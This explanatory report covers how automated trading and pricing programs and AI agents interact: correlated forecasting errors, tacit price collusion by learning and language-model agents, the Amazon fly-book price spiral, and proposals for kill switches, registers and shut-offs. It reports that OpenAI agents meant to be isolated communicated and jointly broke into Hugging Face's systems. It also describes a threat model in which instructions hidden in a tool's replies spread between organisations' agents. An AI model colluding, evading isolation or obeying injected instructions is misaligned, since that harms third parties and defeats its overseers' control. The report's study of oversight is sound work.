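Wang and Saxena summarise several studies of how alike different language models' decisions are, most of which found strong similarities. Eight models' predictions of share prices tended to move together. In a test by Apte, agents that shared a prompt (the written instructions a model receives) concentrated on the same actions. In a prediction market, where people or programs bet on future events, ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

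A standard formula helps to explain that last number. Each forecaster makes errors, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If all the forecasters are equally accurate, the average of n forecasts is as good as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten forecasters are worth about 1.4 independent ones if the correlation between their errors is about 0.68, though the study may have calculated its figure in another way. At the same correlation, 1,000 forecasters are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more forecasters barely helps because averaging cancels their separate errors but leaves the ones they share.

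Markets normally benefit when traders make different mistakes. If some people think a share is worth $45 and others $55, the pessimists sell to the optimists and the price stays near $50. But if everyone makes the same mistake and thinks it is worth $45, no one will buy at $50.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, build this idea into a theory of investment. Each AI investor in their model sees the true value of a signal plus two errors, one shared by all AI investors and one of its own. Meng and Chen set the weight of the shared error at 0.6. If the two kinds of error are equally large, any two AI investors' errors have a correlation of 0.36, and any number of AI investors together provide less information than three independent investors would.

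That 0.6 is an assumption, and the paper's tests are simulations fitted to real data, not observations of AI agents trading. Its account of the Flash Crash is also doubtful. The programs of the fund, the arbitrageurs and the high-frequency traders did different things, and the crash came from how they interacted, whereas Meng and Chen blame similar programs for executing similar strategies at the same time.

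The 400 simulated agents are less like the trading programs of 2010 and more like the banks that may have sold sterling in 2016 because they all had to hedge the same kind of options. An engineer could have found the problem in Wang and Saxena's simulation by showing one model one fake headline and seeing that it sold everything, whereas finding the 2010 problem in advance would have required everyone's programs. The number of agents in the simulation determined how much harm the selling did. Such a crash is only partly emergent, because a flaw shared by every agent explains much of it.

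### Acting alike without copying

Traders can sell at the same time because they copy one another or because they react similarly to the same information. Experiments on herding may produce opposite results depending on which of the two they measure.

A trader may have private reason to think a share is cheap but see five others sell it. The trader can either copy them and sell, or trust the private information and buy. If language models turn out to trust their own information more than people do, they will be less prone to panics that spread from one trader to the next. But this gives no protection when that information is a headline every other agent has read, because the agents can all sell at the same moment without copying each other.

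Similar strategies can also do harm without shared news. In August 2007 one or more large funds that traded shares by mathematical rules had to sell quickly. Other funds with similar portfolios lost money as prices moved against them, though they had no formal connection to the sellers. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, treat this as a precedent for AI agents that learn from the same public data. In their simulation of two agents, the risk of both suffering a drawdown (a fall from an earlier peak in value) rises from 39.2% in calm conditions to 79.3% in stressed ones. The data are entirely synthetic, so these figures illustrate a method and are not a forecast.

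Language-model traders may behave more alike as the models improve. Wang and Saxena cite a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which language-model traders read the same misleading commentary and mispriced an asset together. The more capable models acted more alike, which would make sense if a text has one best reading and more capable models tend to find it. Their agreement is useful when the text is accurate, because the price moves quickly to where it should be, but it leads them to make the same mistake when the text is wrong.

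Simulation results depend on how the agents are set up. Agents that share a model, prompt and news feed and sell whole positions at once will probably produce crashes. The same model may look harmless if the agents receive separate information and place small orders. A firm can choose its own prompt and order sizes, but it usually doesn't know what its competitors have chosen.

### Programs that learn to hold back

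Agents can also profit by coordinating. The economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied programs that learn to trade by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and repeating those that earned a reward. According to Aldridge and Krawciw's summary, the programs learned to sustain profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intention to collude.

To see the temptation, suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $10 is worth $12. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raise the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

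| What they do | Shares bought | Price they pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 500 each | $11.00 | $500 each |
| One buys more | 750 and 500 | $11.25 | $562.50 and $375 |
| Both compete | 667 each | $11.33 | $444 each |

The two traders together earn the most if both limit their buying, but each can gain $62.50 by buying more while the other doesn't. A price-trigger strategy removes this incentive. Each trader limits its buying as long as the price stays near $11.00, and competes for several rounds if the price goes higher. Buying more then earns a trader $62.50 once but costs it about $56 in each round of competition that follows, so after two such rounds it is worse off than if it had held back. The traders need to watch only the price, which is public.

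The researchers found a second route that requires no such threat. A learning program may abandon a good strategy too early, for example because it bought aggressively twice and lost money both times through bad luck. If both programs make this error, both trade cautiously and share the higher profit, so they appear to be colluding.

Either way, the programs make too little use of their information. In the example, the price stops at $11.00 instead of $11.33, so other investors learn less from it about the true value of $12. The market also becomes less liquid. Unlike a crash, the harm is slow and hard to notice, but it fits the idea of an outcome that no principal instructed.

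In later work on bubbles, Dou and colleagues found that in some conditions the learning programs failed to coordinate, which kept prices stable. In others, the programs learned to ride a bubble together, which made prices less stable. In a further study, programs that could plan ahead learned to create bubbles and profit from them when many other traders were chasing price movements.

These programs learned by trading against one another many times. A language model learns its behavior mostly from text, and an agent that uses one may never have traded repeatedly against the same rivals. The studies show what can happen when programs adapt to each other for long enough, and would apply more directly to trading agents that firms retrain on their own profits.

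### The Bank of England and market-wide kill switches

In May 2024 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that "deep trading agents", programs based on neural networks, might collude or worsen volatility (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). He feared a "brittle and highly correlated financial market" (FIN., *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*). In October 2025, however, he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

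Parliament's Treasury Committee then accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejected this in her letter of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Bank was already running simulations focused on herding that could amplify a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

In her June speech, Breeden warned that agents could "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers" and so amplify volatility when markets are under stress. She thought it unrealistic to rely on a human to oversee every action an agent takes. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the innovation arm of the BIS on Project Logos, an experiment that places agents built on language models in a simulated market to find out which design features lead to herding.

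She said such work could explore whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough, whether the agents' goals could include public policy objectives, and whether authorities need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, a report of the speech, presented this as a signal that AI needs its own regulation. The speech was more tentative. She said that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed" and announced no new rule.

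Building public objectives into agents creates a conflict of interest. An agent that holds its client's shares during a panic may help the market, but the client loses money if the price keeps falling, so clients would prefer an agent that sells first. Unless a rule applied to every agent, those that held on would lose clients to those that sold.

Breeden's phrase also covers two remedies. The US share market already has a circuit breaker, which works the same way whether people or programs caused prices to fall. A kill switch for AI agents would stop only their orders. An exchange could operate it only if it knew which orders came from agents, so firms would have to label those orders.

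Whether it would help depends on what the agents were doing in the market. In both columns of this invented example, the market starts with $50 million in bids and $80 million in sell orders, or $1.60 of selling for each dollar of bids.

| | Agents are mostly selling | Agents are mostly buying |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of bids | 40% | 70% |
| Agents' share of sell orders | 70% | 30% to 40%, here 40% |
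| Bids left after the switch | $30 million | $15 million |
| Sell orders left after the switch | $24 million | $48 million |
| Selling for each dollar of bids | $0.80 | $3.20 |

The switch halves the pressure on prices in one case and doubles it in the other. An authority would therefore need to know, within minutes, the agents' share of both buying and selling. It would also have to decide that the models were "faulty", which is difficult because agents that sell on a false headline look exactly like agents that sell on a true one until somebody has checked the story.

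By November the Bank of England had more reason to worry about agents in general. The summary of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) mentions recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics", but connects them mainly with cyber and operational risks. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also examined what could happen in markets when many agents respond to similar information.

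### Whether existing rules are enough

Several British officials think current law can deal with AI agents, at least for now. Hall returned to the subject in a speech published on 11 November 2026, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. But he did not ask for new regulations. According to Legal 500, he spoke of a "new age of delegation" and said people have always had to worry about whether those who act for them share their aims.

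Nikhil Rathi, head of the FCA, told MPs in October that the regulator wanted to make full use of its existing powers before asking for more. Later that month the FCA and three other regulators issued a joint statement on personal agents, which act for individual users. The regulators said that existing law applies and that deploying an autonomous agent does not reduce an organisation's responsibility.

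This position has a good deal in its favour because rules that apply to a firm's conduct rather than its technology don't become outdated with each new model, and a firm can't escape them by blaming its software. They suit a case like Knight's, where one company's carelessness caused the damage.

They work less well for correlated selling. If 400 owners have agents that sell on the same false report, each owner was entitled to sell those shares. Some may have been careless in trusting one headline, but a regulator who examined each owner separately would find a small mistake and a small sale. Collusion without an agreement poses a similar difficulty. Aldridge and Krawciw note that a review of the participants' intentions would not detect it, because no participant intends to collude.

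Regulators can address this without new powers by collecting information that no single firm has. The FCA has confirmed that its existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to serious AI failures and near misses. If several firms reported that their agents had tried to sell because of the same false story, the FCA could see the pattern before it caused a crash.

The October survey gives another reason to look across firms. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material to their business, and 81% of respondents relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts to manage such systems. A supplier can assure a firm that a model is accurate and secure, but the firm would also need to know how many competitors use the same model, and with what instructions, to judge whether any buyers will remain when its own agent sells.

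## Interacting agents outside financial markets

Most things are sold outside exchanges by shops that set their own prices, often with programs that react to competitors' prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which over a third of sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. These programs can interact as badly as trading programs, and shops have no circuit breaker to halt sales when that happens.

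### A $23.7 million book about flies

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print academic book. Fifteen sellers offered used copies from $35.54, while two others offered new copies from $1,730,045.91. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how Eisen tracked the prices of the two new copies and worked out the rules that set them.

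Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times its rival bordeebook's. Hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589). Nobody knows what the sellers charged at first, but the table shows what happens if bordeebook starts at $100.

| Rounds | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
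| 10 | $1,078 |
| 20 | $11,600 |
| 30 | $125,000 |
| 40 | $1.35 million |
| 52 | $23.4 million |

At one round a day, this takes just over seven weeks. The rules fit the real prices almost exactly. Bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million when Eisen first looked, and ten more rounds bring it to the peak of $23,698,655.93 that he saw on 18 April.

Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath evidently wanted to have the cheapest new copy by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so it needed to charge more than profnath did. If either seller had kept its price at $100, the other would have settled at a fixed price, $99.83 for profnath or $127.06 for bordeebook. The spiral needed both rules, and any two multipliers whose product is greater than 1 would have caused it.

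The book's price spiral is a clearer case of an emergent outcome than the Flash Crash, because it involved no unusually large order and no bad news. But neither seller had set a price ceiling. Victor Rosenman, whose company sells pricing software, told CNN (*A Flash Crash On Amazon?*, 2011) that a ceiling would have prevented the problem and that leaving it out was "a very basic mistake". Either seller could have prevented the spiral by adding a ceiling to its own program. If bordeebook had never charged more than $200, profnath would have stopped at $199.66. No single high-frequency trader could have prevented the Flash Crash by changing only its own program.

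The sellers also had plenty of time to notice, but apparently neither was looking. Rosenman said nobody can manage prices by hand for more than 100 items, and these were large sellers, one with 125,000 customer ratings in a year. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Whoever reset the price may not have changed the rule, because by the following Monday a new copy cost $976.98 and Eisen thought the climb had begun again. The mistake did little harm, since anyone who wanted to read the book could buy a used copy.

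### Programs that learn not to undercut

A price that is 20% too high is harder to notice than a price of $23 million, and it does more harm because people pay it.

Competition normally keeps prices down because a seller can win customers by undercutting its rivals. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price, it earns $14 that day, but then the other cuts too and both earn $8 a day from then on. Cutting the price earns a shop $22 instead of $20 over two days, but $62 instead of $70 over a week, so a shop will cut if it plans two days ahead but not if it plans a week ahead. Trading programs can learn to compete less aggressively for a similar reason.

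Calvano and his co-authors tested whether pricing programs discover this without help. They used Q-learning, the trial-and-reward method described earlier. In the basic version, two programs each chose from 15 prices and remembered only what both had charged in the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations with 15 choices in each, so each program kept a table of 3,375 estimates of how much a choice was worth. After each period, it updated one of them. With the settings that the researchers examined most closely, the rule was:

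new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this period + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The last term lets a program learn that a price cut can be a bad idea even though it raises profit today. If cutting tends to lead to both sellers charging little, the program's estimate for cutting gradually falls.

The programs' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If competition would have brought in $100 and a monopoly $200, they would have made between $170 and $190. Nobody had programmed them to collude, and they could not communicate. When one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones. When the researchers made the programs give much less weight to future profits, most of the extra profit disappeared. This suggests that the high prices came from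 a strategy the programs had learned rather than a failure to learn to compete.

The experiment's weakness is how long it took. At typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down. A shop that changed its prices once a minute would need more than a year and a half, and one that changed them daily would need over 2,300 years. Prices started to rise much earlier, but few shops would tolerate a long period of near-random pricing.

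### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

No public record shows which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, describes how they looked for sudden changes in four behaviors: how many times a day a station changed its price, and how it responded to competitors, to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met that test. Stations that were about to become more profitable might also have been more likely to buy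 the software, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how common adoption was across its brand.

Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In areas with only two or three stations, margins rose only if all the stations had adopted. In those cases, they rose by almost 40% compared with areas where none had.

Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, which suggests that the software raised margins elsewhere by weakening competition. If it had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. Where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. A price cut that everyone matches at once wins no customers, so stations have little reason to make one.

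This is good indirect evidence that the software weakened competition, but it does not prove that programs learned to collude by themselves. Competing stations may have bought the same software from one supplier, which could have used data from all of them, and the researchers could not see which stations had bought which software. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

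A driver would barely notice the effect. If a station's margin rises by 40% from 8 cents a litre, filling a 50-litre tank costs €1.60 more. A circuit breaker would not help, because the price doesn't collapse or jump, and halting sales for 15 minutes would not lower it.

### Language models that set prices

Language models can reach high prices without hundreds of thousands of rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), agents charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude, and small changes in their prompts affected how much more they charged. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises these experiments and reports that prices rose further when the researchers inserted worries about a price war into an agent's written reasoning.

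These agents were more alike than real competitors are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tried various combinations of sellers, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent "patient" or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

| Sellers in the simulated market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
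| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

The short-sighted agent had the same effect as the shop that plans only two days ahead, because its gain from undercutting was larger than the loss it expected. An agent with less data can't reliably detect when its rival has undercut it, so it can't punish the rival. The German results fit this pattern, because margins rose only where every station had adopted the software.

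But *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cautions that combining different language models does not reliably disrupt collusion. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a market in which it should be harder to keep prices high, because two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Conventional learning programs usually drove the price down close to cost. After 10 million rounds, they had done so in 20 of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB, but two UCB programs kept their prices near the maximum.

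The results for language models depended on how the researchers connected them to the market. Agents that read a full list of recent prices, including their rival's, and named one price each round kept prices high. Other agents read a summary and only occasionally updated a set of probabilities. A simple program drew each round's price from those probabilities. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards cost. In some mixed markets, one agent held its price high while the other learned to charge a little less. This resembled the pricing of the two booksellers, except that prices had a fixed maximum.

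Bichler and his co-authors avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because of its legal meaning. They also warn that an authority which checks only the model and its prompt may miss the design choices that keep prices high.

Competition authorities would have trouble acting even if they found such an agent. Clark and Ershov explain that the law in most countries targets explicit communication between competitors, so a company that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no rule. They suggest testing software in simulated markets to find programs that punish competitors for cutting prices. Such testing would be easier than proving a manager's intent, but testing one program may reveal little if the result depends on which rivals it meets.

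Telling agents not to collude may help, though the evidence conflicts. Keppo and his co-authors found that their agents responded to such an instruction. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes another experiment in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion but an enforcement mechanism did.

All of these results for language models come from simulations. Keppo and his co-authors report that Delta Air Lines has said it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but they consider such uses too recent to have produced enough public data to study.

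### Agents that shop

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft project, simulates a market in which both buyers and sellers use agents. Customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay. The researchers use the simulation to measure how much customers gain from such a market and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias.

A bias in shopping agents can raise prices even if sellers never learn to cooperate. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the same bias without agreeing to do so. Suppose shopping agents tend to buy the first acceptable offer on a list. The platform learns to charge sellers $3 per sale for the top position, and the seller who pays for it raises its price from $20 to $23. A thousand customers then pay $3,000 more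 in total.

Shopping agents can also interfere with one another. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 customers each have an agent that sends a job to one of two computing providers and checks every minute which provider is less busy. Each provider can handle 600 jobs promptly.

| Time | Jobs at provider A | Jobs at provider B |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 550 | 450 |
| 9:01 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 9:02 | 1,000 | 0 |

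At 9:00 everyone was getting prompt service. Then all 550 agents at provider A saw that provider B was less busy and switched. This overloaded B, so a minute later everybody switched back. Each agent made a sensible choice for its principal, but the customers as a group would have been better off if none had moved. If each agent at the busier provider had switched with probability one in ten, about 55 would have moved and the load would have been nearly even.

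A customer who noticed the cycle could tell one agent to stop switching, but the other 999 would continue. The providers could end the cycle by charging a fee for switching or requiring customers to stay for an hour. Stopping all the agents at 9:01 would be a poor remedy because it would leave every customer with the overloaded provider.

### Who had the authority to stop them

Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by who governs the agents. One organisation may control all of them, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority.

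In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI ran all of the agents, so a single company had the authority to stop them.

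| Case | Principals | Did anyone choose the result? | Speed | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly book | Two sellers | No | One round a day | Either seller, or Amazon |
| German petrol | Many station owners | Nobody has shown that they did | No sudden change | Any station, at a cost to itself. Authorities would need proof of an offence. |
| Switching between providers (hypothetical) | 1,000 customers | No | One switch a minute | The providers |
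| Hugging Face | One company | OpenAI did not, but the agents worked together on the attack | Several days | OpenAI |

The authority to intervene is of little use if nobody notices the problem. Amazon could have caught the book's rising price with a simple rule, such as holding back any new copy priced at more than 100 times the cheapest used one, which would have stopped the spiral at $3,554. A rule like this would not work for petrol, because a 40% increase in a margin of 8 cents adds only 3.2 cents to the price of a litre, and a change in the cost of oil can easily do the same.

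## How far the lessons carry over to general AI agents

AI agents already shop, book travel and write software for many different owners. The cases described so far differ from this one in most of the ways that matter for judging what these agents might do together.

| Case | Principals | Fault or interaction | Speed | How alike the programs were | Who could halt it | Did the harm reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
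| US shares and futures, 2010 | Thousands | Interaction, probably set off by one large sale | Minutes | Varied | Exchanges | Most prices did, within the hour |
| Fly book, 2011 | Two | Interaction | Weeks | Two different rules | Either seller, or Amazon | There was little harm |
| Knight, 2012 | One | Fault | 45 minutes | One faulty routine | Knight | No |
| Treasuries, 2014 | Many | Probably interaction | 12 minutes | Varied | The futures exchange, in part | Mostly |
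| Sterling, 2016 | Many | Probably interaction | 38 seconds | Banks hedged alike | Nobody, for the whole market | Partly |
| German petrol, from 2017 | Many | Probably interaction | No sudden change | Unknown | Nobody quickly | No |
| Crypto, 2025 | Many | Interaction, plus a pricing flaw | Half an hour | Similar liquidation rules | Each exchange, for itself | Partly |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | One | Agents worked together | Days | One company's agents | OpenAI | A break-in cannot be undone |

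How fast harm happens is a poor guide to whether anyone stops it. Petrol margins rose slowly and nobody brought them down, while the fastest part of the E-mini's fall ended with a five-second trading pause. In these cases, it was mostly prices that recovered. Knight's money, the drivers' payments and the crypto traders' closed positions did not come back by themselves. Most of what AI agents do does not involve setting prices, so the harm they cause may not reverse itself either.

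### What markets have that other settings may lack

Several features make a market crash easier to stop or repair. Everyone watches the same price, all trades pass through known venues, and most trades can wait 15 minutes. Exchanges can also cancel bad trades, and they keep records of who traded. Reid and colleagues treat financial circuit breakers as the standard model for halting AI agents across many platforms. How well that model carries over depends partly on how many of these features exist elsewhere.

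A share's price reflects what everyone trading it is doing, so a sudden fall is visible to all of them. Some other systems have a comparable figure, such as the frequency of an electricity grid, which drops when demand exceeds supply. But Reid and colleagues imagine an attack that no such figure would reveal. Many organisations' agents use the same online tool, and an attacker hides instructions in its replies. Some agents obey the instructions and others pass them on in summaries. Within hours the instructions are running at dozens of organisations that have never dealt with one another, while the traffic looks routine.

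In theory, somebody could map which agents influence which and look for unusual concentrations, but nobody has built the tools to do this on the open internet. Any threshold would also go out of date. A booking agent might pass its tests when a handful of other agents use the same marketplace, then compete with dozens six months later. US exchanges had a similar problem when they set trading halts at fixed point drops in the Dow, but they at least knew how far the index had risen.

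The operator of a shopping platform could stop every agent on it, much as US exchanges stop trading together. Reid and colleagues explain that on the open internet, no single operator can halt a failure that spreads between platforms, and no standards body has brought the operators together to plan for one. An operator's legal protection is also unclear. A company that stopped 10,000 agents because of a false alarm might face claims from all their owners, which gives it a reason to hesitate.

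Some of agents' actions do pass through a few gateways. When an agent buys something with Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, the shop and the banks can tell that an agent made the purchase. A card network could therefore, in principle, pause agents' purchases without stopping people's. A company that runs a language model could cut off every agent that depends on it, but this would also stop useful work and would not affect models that people run on their own computers. A-Team Insight, a trade publication on financial technology, reports that firms design important services to survive failures. If a service goes down at one site, it may restart at another, even if someone switched it off on purpose.

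A pause can also do harm. A self-driving car that stops in traffic may cause an accident. Even an office task can be risky to interrupt. If an agent is moving a family's home insurance to a cheaper company and is halted after cancelling the old policy but before buying the new one, the family is uninsured until somebody restarts the agent.

Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, describe a case where the halt might fail. Several electricity companies control their customers' car chargers and appliances, and each company's program switches them on when demand is lowest. If all the programs choose 2 a.m., the surge could cause blackouts. Switching the devices off would reduce the load, but the blackouts may have disabled the communication networks that carry the command.

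Exchanges could cancel trades after the Flash Crash because they could identify each one and return the shares and the money. Similarly, a shop can refund an agent's mistaken purchase, but nobody can take back a confidential file that an agent has sent to a stranger.

Investigators of the E-mini's fall had records of every buyer and seller, and still needed almost five months to report. Many agents on the open internet have no verifiable identity. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. That is nearly 90 agents per person, so a thousand agents praising the same product might represent anywhere from one person to a dozen.

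### Why the precedent may hold

Chiodo and Müller call it an algorithmic collision when two programs follow rules that are each reasonable but combine badly. They illustrate this with a story about a dinner party. The host thought it rude to leave a guest's plate empty, and the guest thought it rude to leave food on a plate, so the host kept serving and the guest kept eating until a third person explained the problem to them. The mechanism doesn't depend on finance. They regard the dangers described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* as a special case in which the programs are AI agents.

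In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect agents to form their own markets. In one example, two people's agents want the same holiday accommodation. One agent gives way in return for payment in an agent currency, which it can later spend on something its user cares about more. If most people had such agents, "high-frequency negotiation" might become as important to society as high-frequency trading is to finance.

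They warn that a crash among agents could then spread to the wider economy. Such a crash might start if the agents' currency began to lose value. Each agent would do best to spend it before the others did, just as each depositor in a bank run does best to withdraw before the others.

The best evidence for Chiodo and Müller's view comes from outside the Flash Crash. The prices of the fly book and of German petrol both rose without an order book or a panic. Their account of the crash itself is shakier, because they say that spoofing partly triggered it, which the research on Sarao's orders makes doubtful. They also count Knight's losses as a collision between programs, although a fault at one firm explains them. But one clear case of two working programs combining badly is enough for their argument, and the booksellers' pricing programs are such a case.

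### Why it may exaggerate the danger

Most US shares were trading at sensible prices again by about 3 p.m. on the day of the crash. Problems also spread unusually easily in markets, because thousands of programs read the same prices and arbitrage links one market to another. By contrast, an agent that books a dentist's appointment affects hardly any other agents.

Agents built on language models are slower than high-frequency traders' programs, which react in fractions of a second, because a language model usually takes seconds to produce an answer. Fortune (2026), however, describes the new generation as faster and calls the Flash Crash and Knight's losses an "early preview" of AI agents.

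Few agents are also connected so far in ways that would let them interact harmfully. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that most used agents internally, where staff could check the results, or gave them narrow tasks such as answering customers from a handbook. Companies rarely connected agents on purpose. *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classes a market meltdown caused by AI traders as a hazard, not an incident, because no harm has happened yet.

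Agents that reason might also notice when something is wrong. An agent that understood what it was doing would not sell a $40 share for a cent. But reasoning gives less protection when the evidence comes from other agents. In an experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, one persuasive, hostile agent joined a debate among several others. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30% of the group shifted towards a false answer.

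Of these points, the recovery in prices is the most convincing for markets but the least convincing elsewhere, because it depended on buyers who could make money from shares that had become too cheap. There is no similar profit in undoing a leak or a road accident.

### Why it may understate the danger

The defence analyst Paul Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that autonomous weapons escalate before people can intervene. For example, two countries might patrol the same waters with armed drones that answer any attack with slightly more force than they received. If a sensor error made one side respond to an attack that never happened, the fighting could escalate as the booksellers' prices did, but with destruction at each step. There is no equivalent of an exchange to halt the fighting, and a country that paused its own drones would leave them exposed, just as a firm that kept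 bidding alone in 2010 risked buying from every seller.

Chiodo and Müller find this prospect harrowing, but they worry more about everyday programs, because states at least know who their rivals are. Two governments can set up a hotline or agree that their drones will withdraw after an unexplained attack. But they are unlikely to show each other their software, so they could not test their drones together.

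A disaster could also spread from one system to another. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article on security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, describes a fictional disaster that begins with a bug at one internet company. Other companies' agents rush to rent servers elsewhere, and agents at the cloud firms mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock customers out. Businesses switch to their own computers, so electricity demand jumps. The power companies' agents impose blackouts, and self-driving cars pull over and block ambulances.

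Each step in the story is debatable, but it is true that nobody has authority over cloud firms, power companies and cars together. Every agent in the story protects its own system, and only the stock markets have an off switch that covers every participant.

The trading programs of 2010 could do little except move prices. Reid and colleagues, citing other researchers, raise the possibility that a group of specialised AI agents might acquire a dangerous ability that none of them has alone. Testing each agent separately would not reveal that ability.

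Dependence on agents can also build up slowly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of human control, because firms took years to hand trading over to programs, even though the collapse took minutes. Firms that tried to go back to trading by hand on the afternoon of the crash found that it was no longer a real alternative. A halt is much less useful if people can no longer do the work themselves while the agents are stopped.

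This view is better supported on remedies than on likelihood. Nobody can halt agents across the whole open internet today, but no disaster on this scale has happened, and there is no good estimate of how likely one is.

### Registers, licences and automatic shut-offs

Chiodo and Müller propose a register of the most important algorithmic systems, recording who controls each one and how it behaves. In support, they calculate that by dealing with half of all programs, a regulator deals with about three-quarters of the possible collisions between pairs. Twenty programs can form 190 pairs, for example, and the ten left after the regulator has dealt with half can form only 45.

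This assumes that one well-controlled program makes a pair safe. With ten of the 20 programs under control, 45 of the 190 pairs contain two controlled programs, 100 contain one and 45 contain none. The regulator has dealt with 76% of the pairs if one controlled program is enough, but only 24% if both must be controlled. One would have been enough for the fly book, where either seller could have set a price ceiling. It isn't enough for self-driving cars, because a careful car can still be hit by a careless one. Counting pairs also leaves out crashes in which many sellers use up the same bids.

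A register would not have revealed much about the fund's program in 2010. An entry could have accurately described the algorithm as selling a chosen percentage of trading volume, but it would not have shown that someone would choose 9% and no minimum price on 6 May. An AI agent's behaviour depends even more on its principal's instructions.

Chiodo and Müller would also license the people or companies that develop and deploy such systems. Applicants would have to pass a test and could lose the licence if their work caused harm. Training might well teach people to set a minimum price. But Knight was already a regulated broker whose chief executive had to certify its controls every year. A licence helps the authorities identify whom to pursue, but it is weak evidence that a system is safe.

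An automatic shut-off would stop a program when the speed, scale or pattern of its actions changed suddenly, so nobody would have to predict a collision. Chiodo and Müller suggest that a limit of $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight. That limit would have stopped the faulty router, but it would also have interrupted Knight's trading on ordinary days. It allowed only $390 million of trades in a day of six and a half hours, and Knight did about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Reid and colleagues suggest limits on each agent's actions, use of resources and use of tools, but acknowledge that thresholds are hard to set.

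Chiodo and Müller also claim that only one party to a collision needs a working shut-off. The 2010 share market is a counterexample, because many firms had automatic shut-offs that worked as intended and the bids still disappeared.

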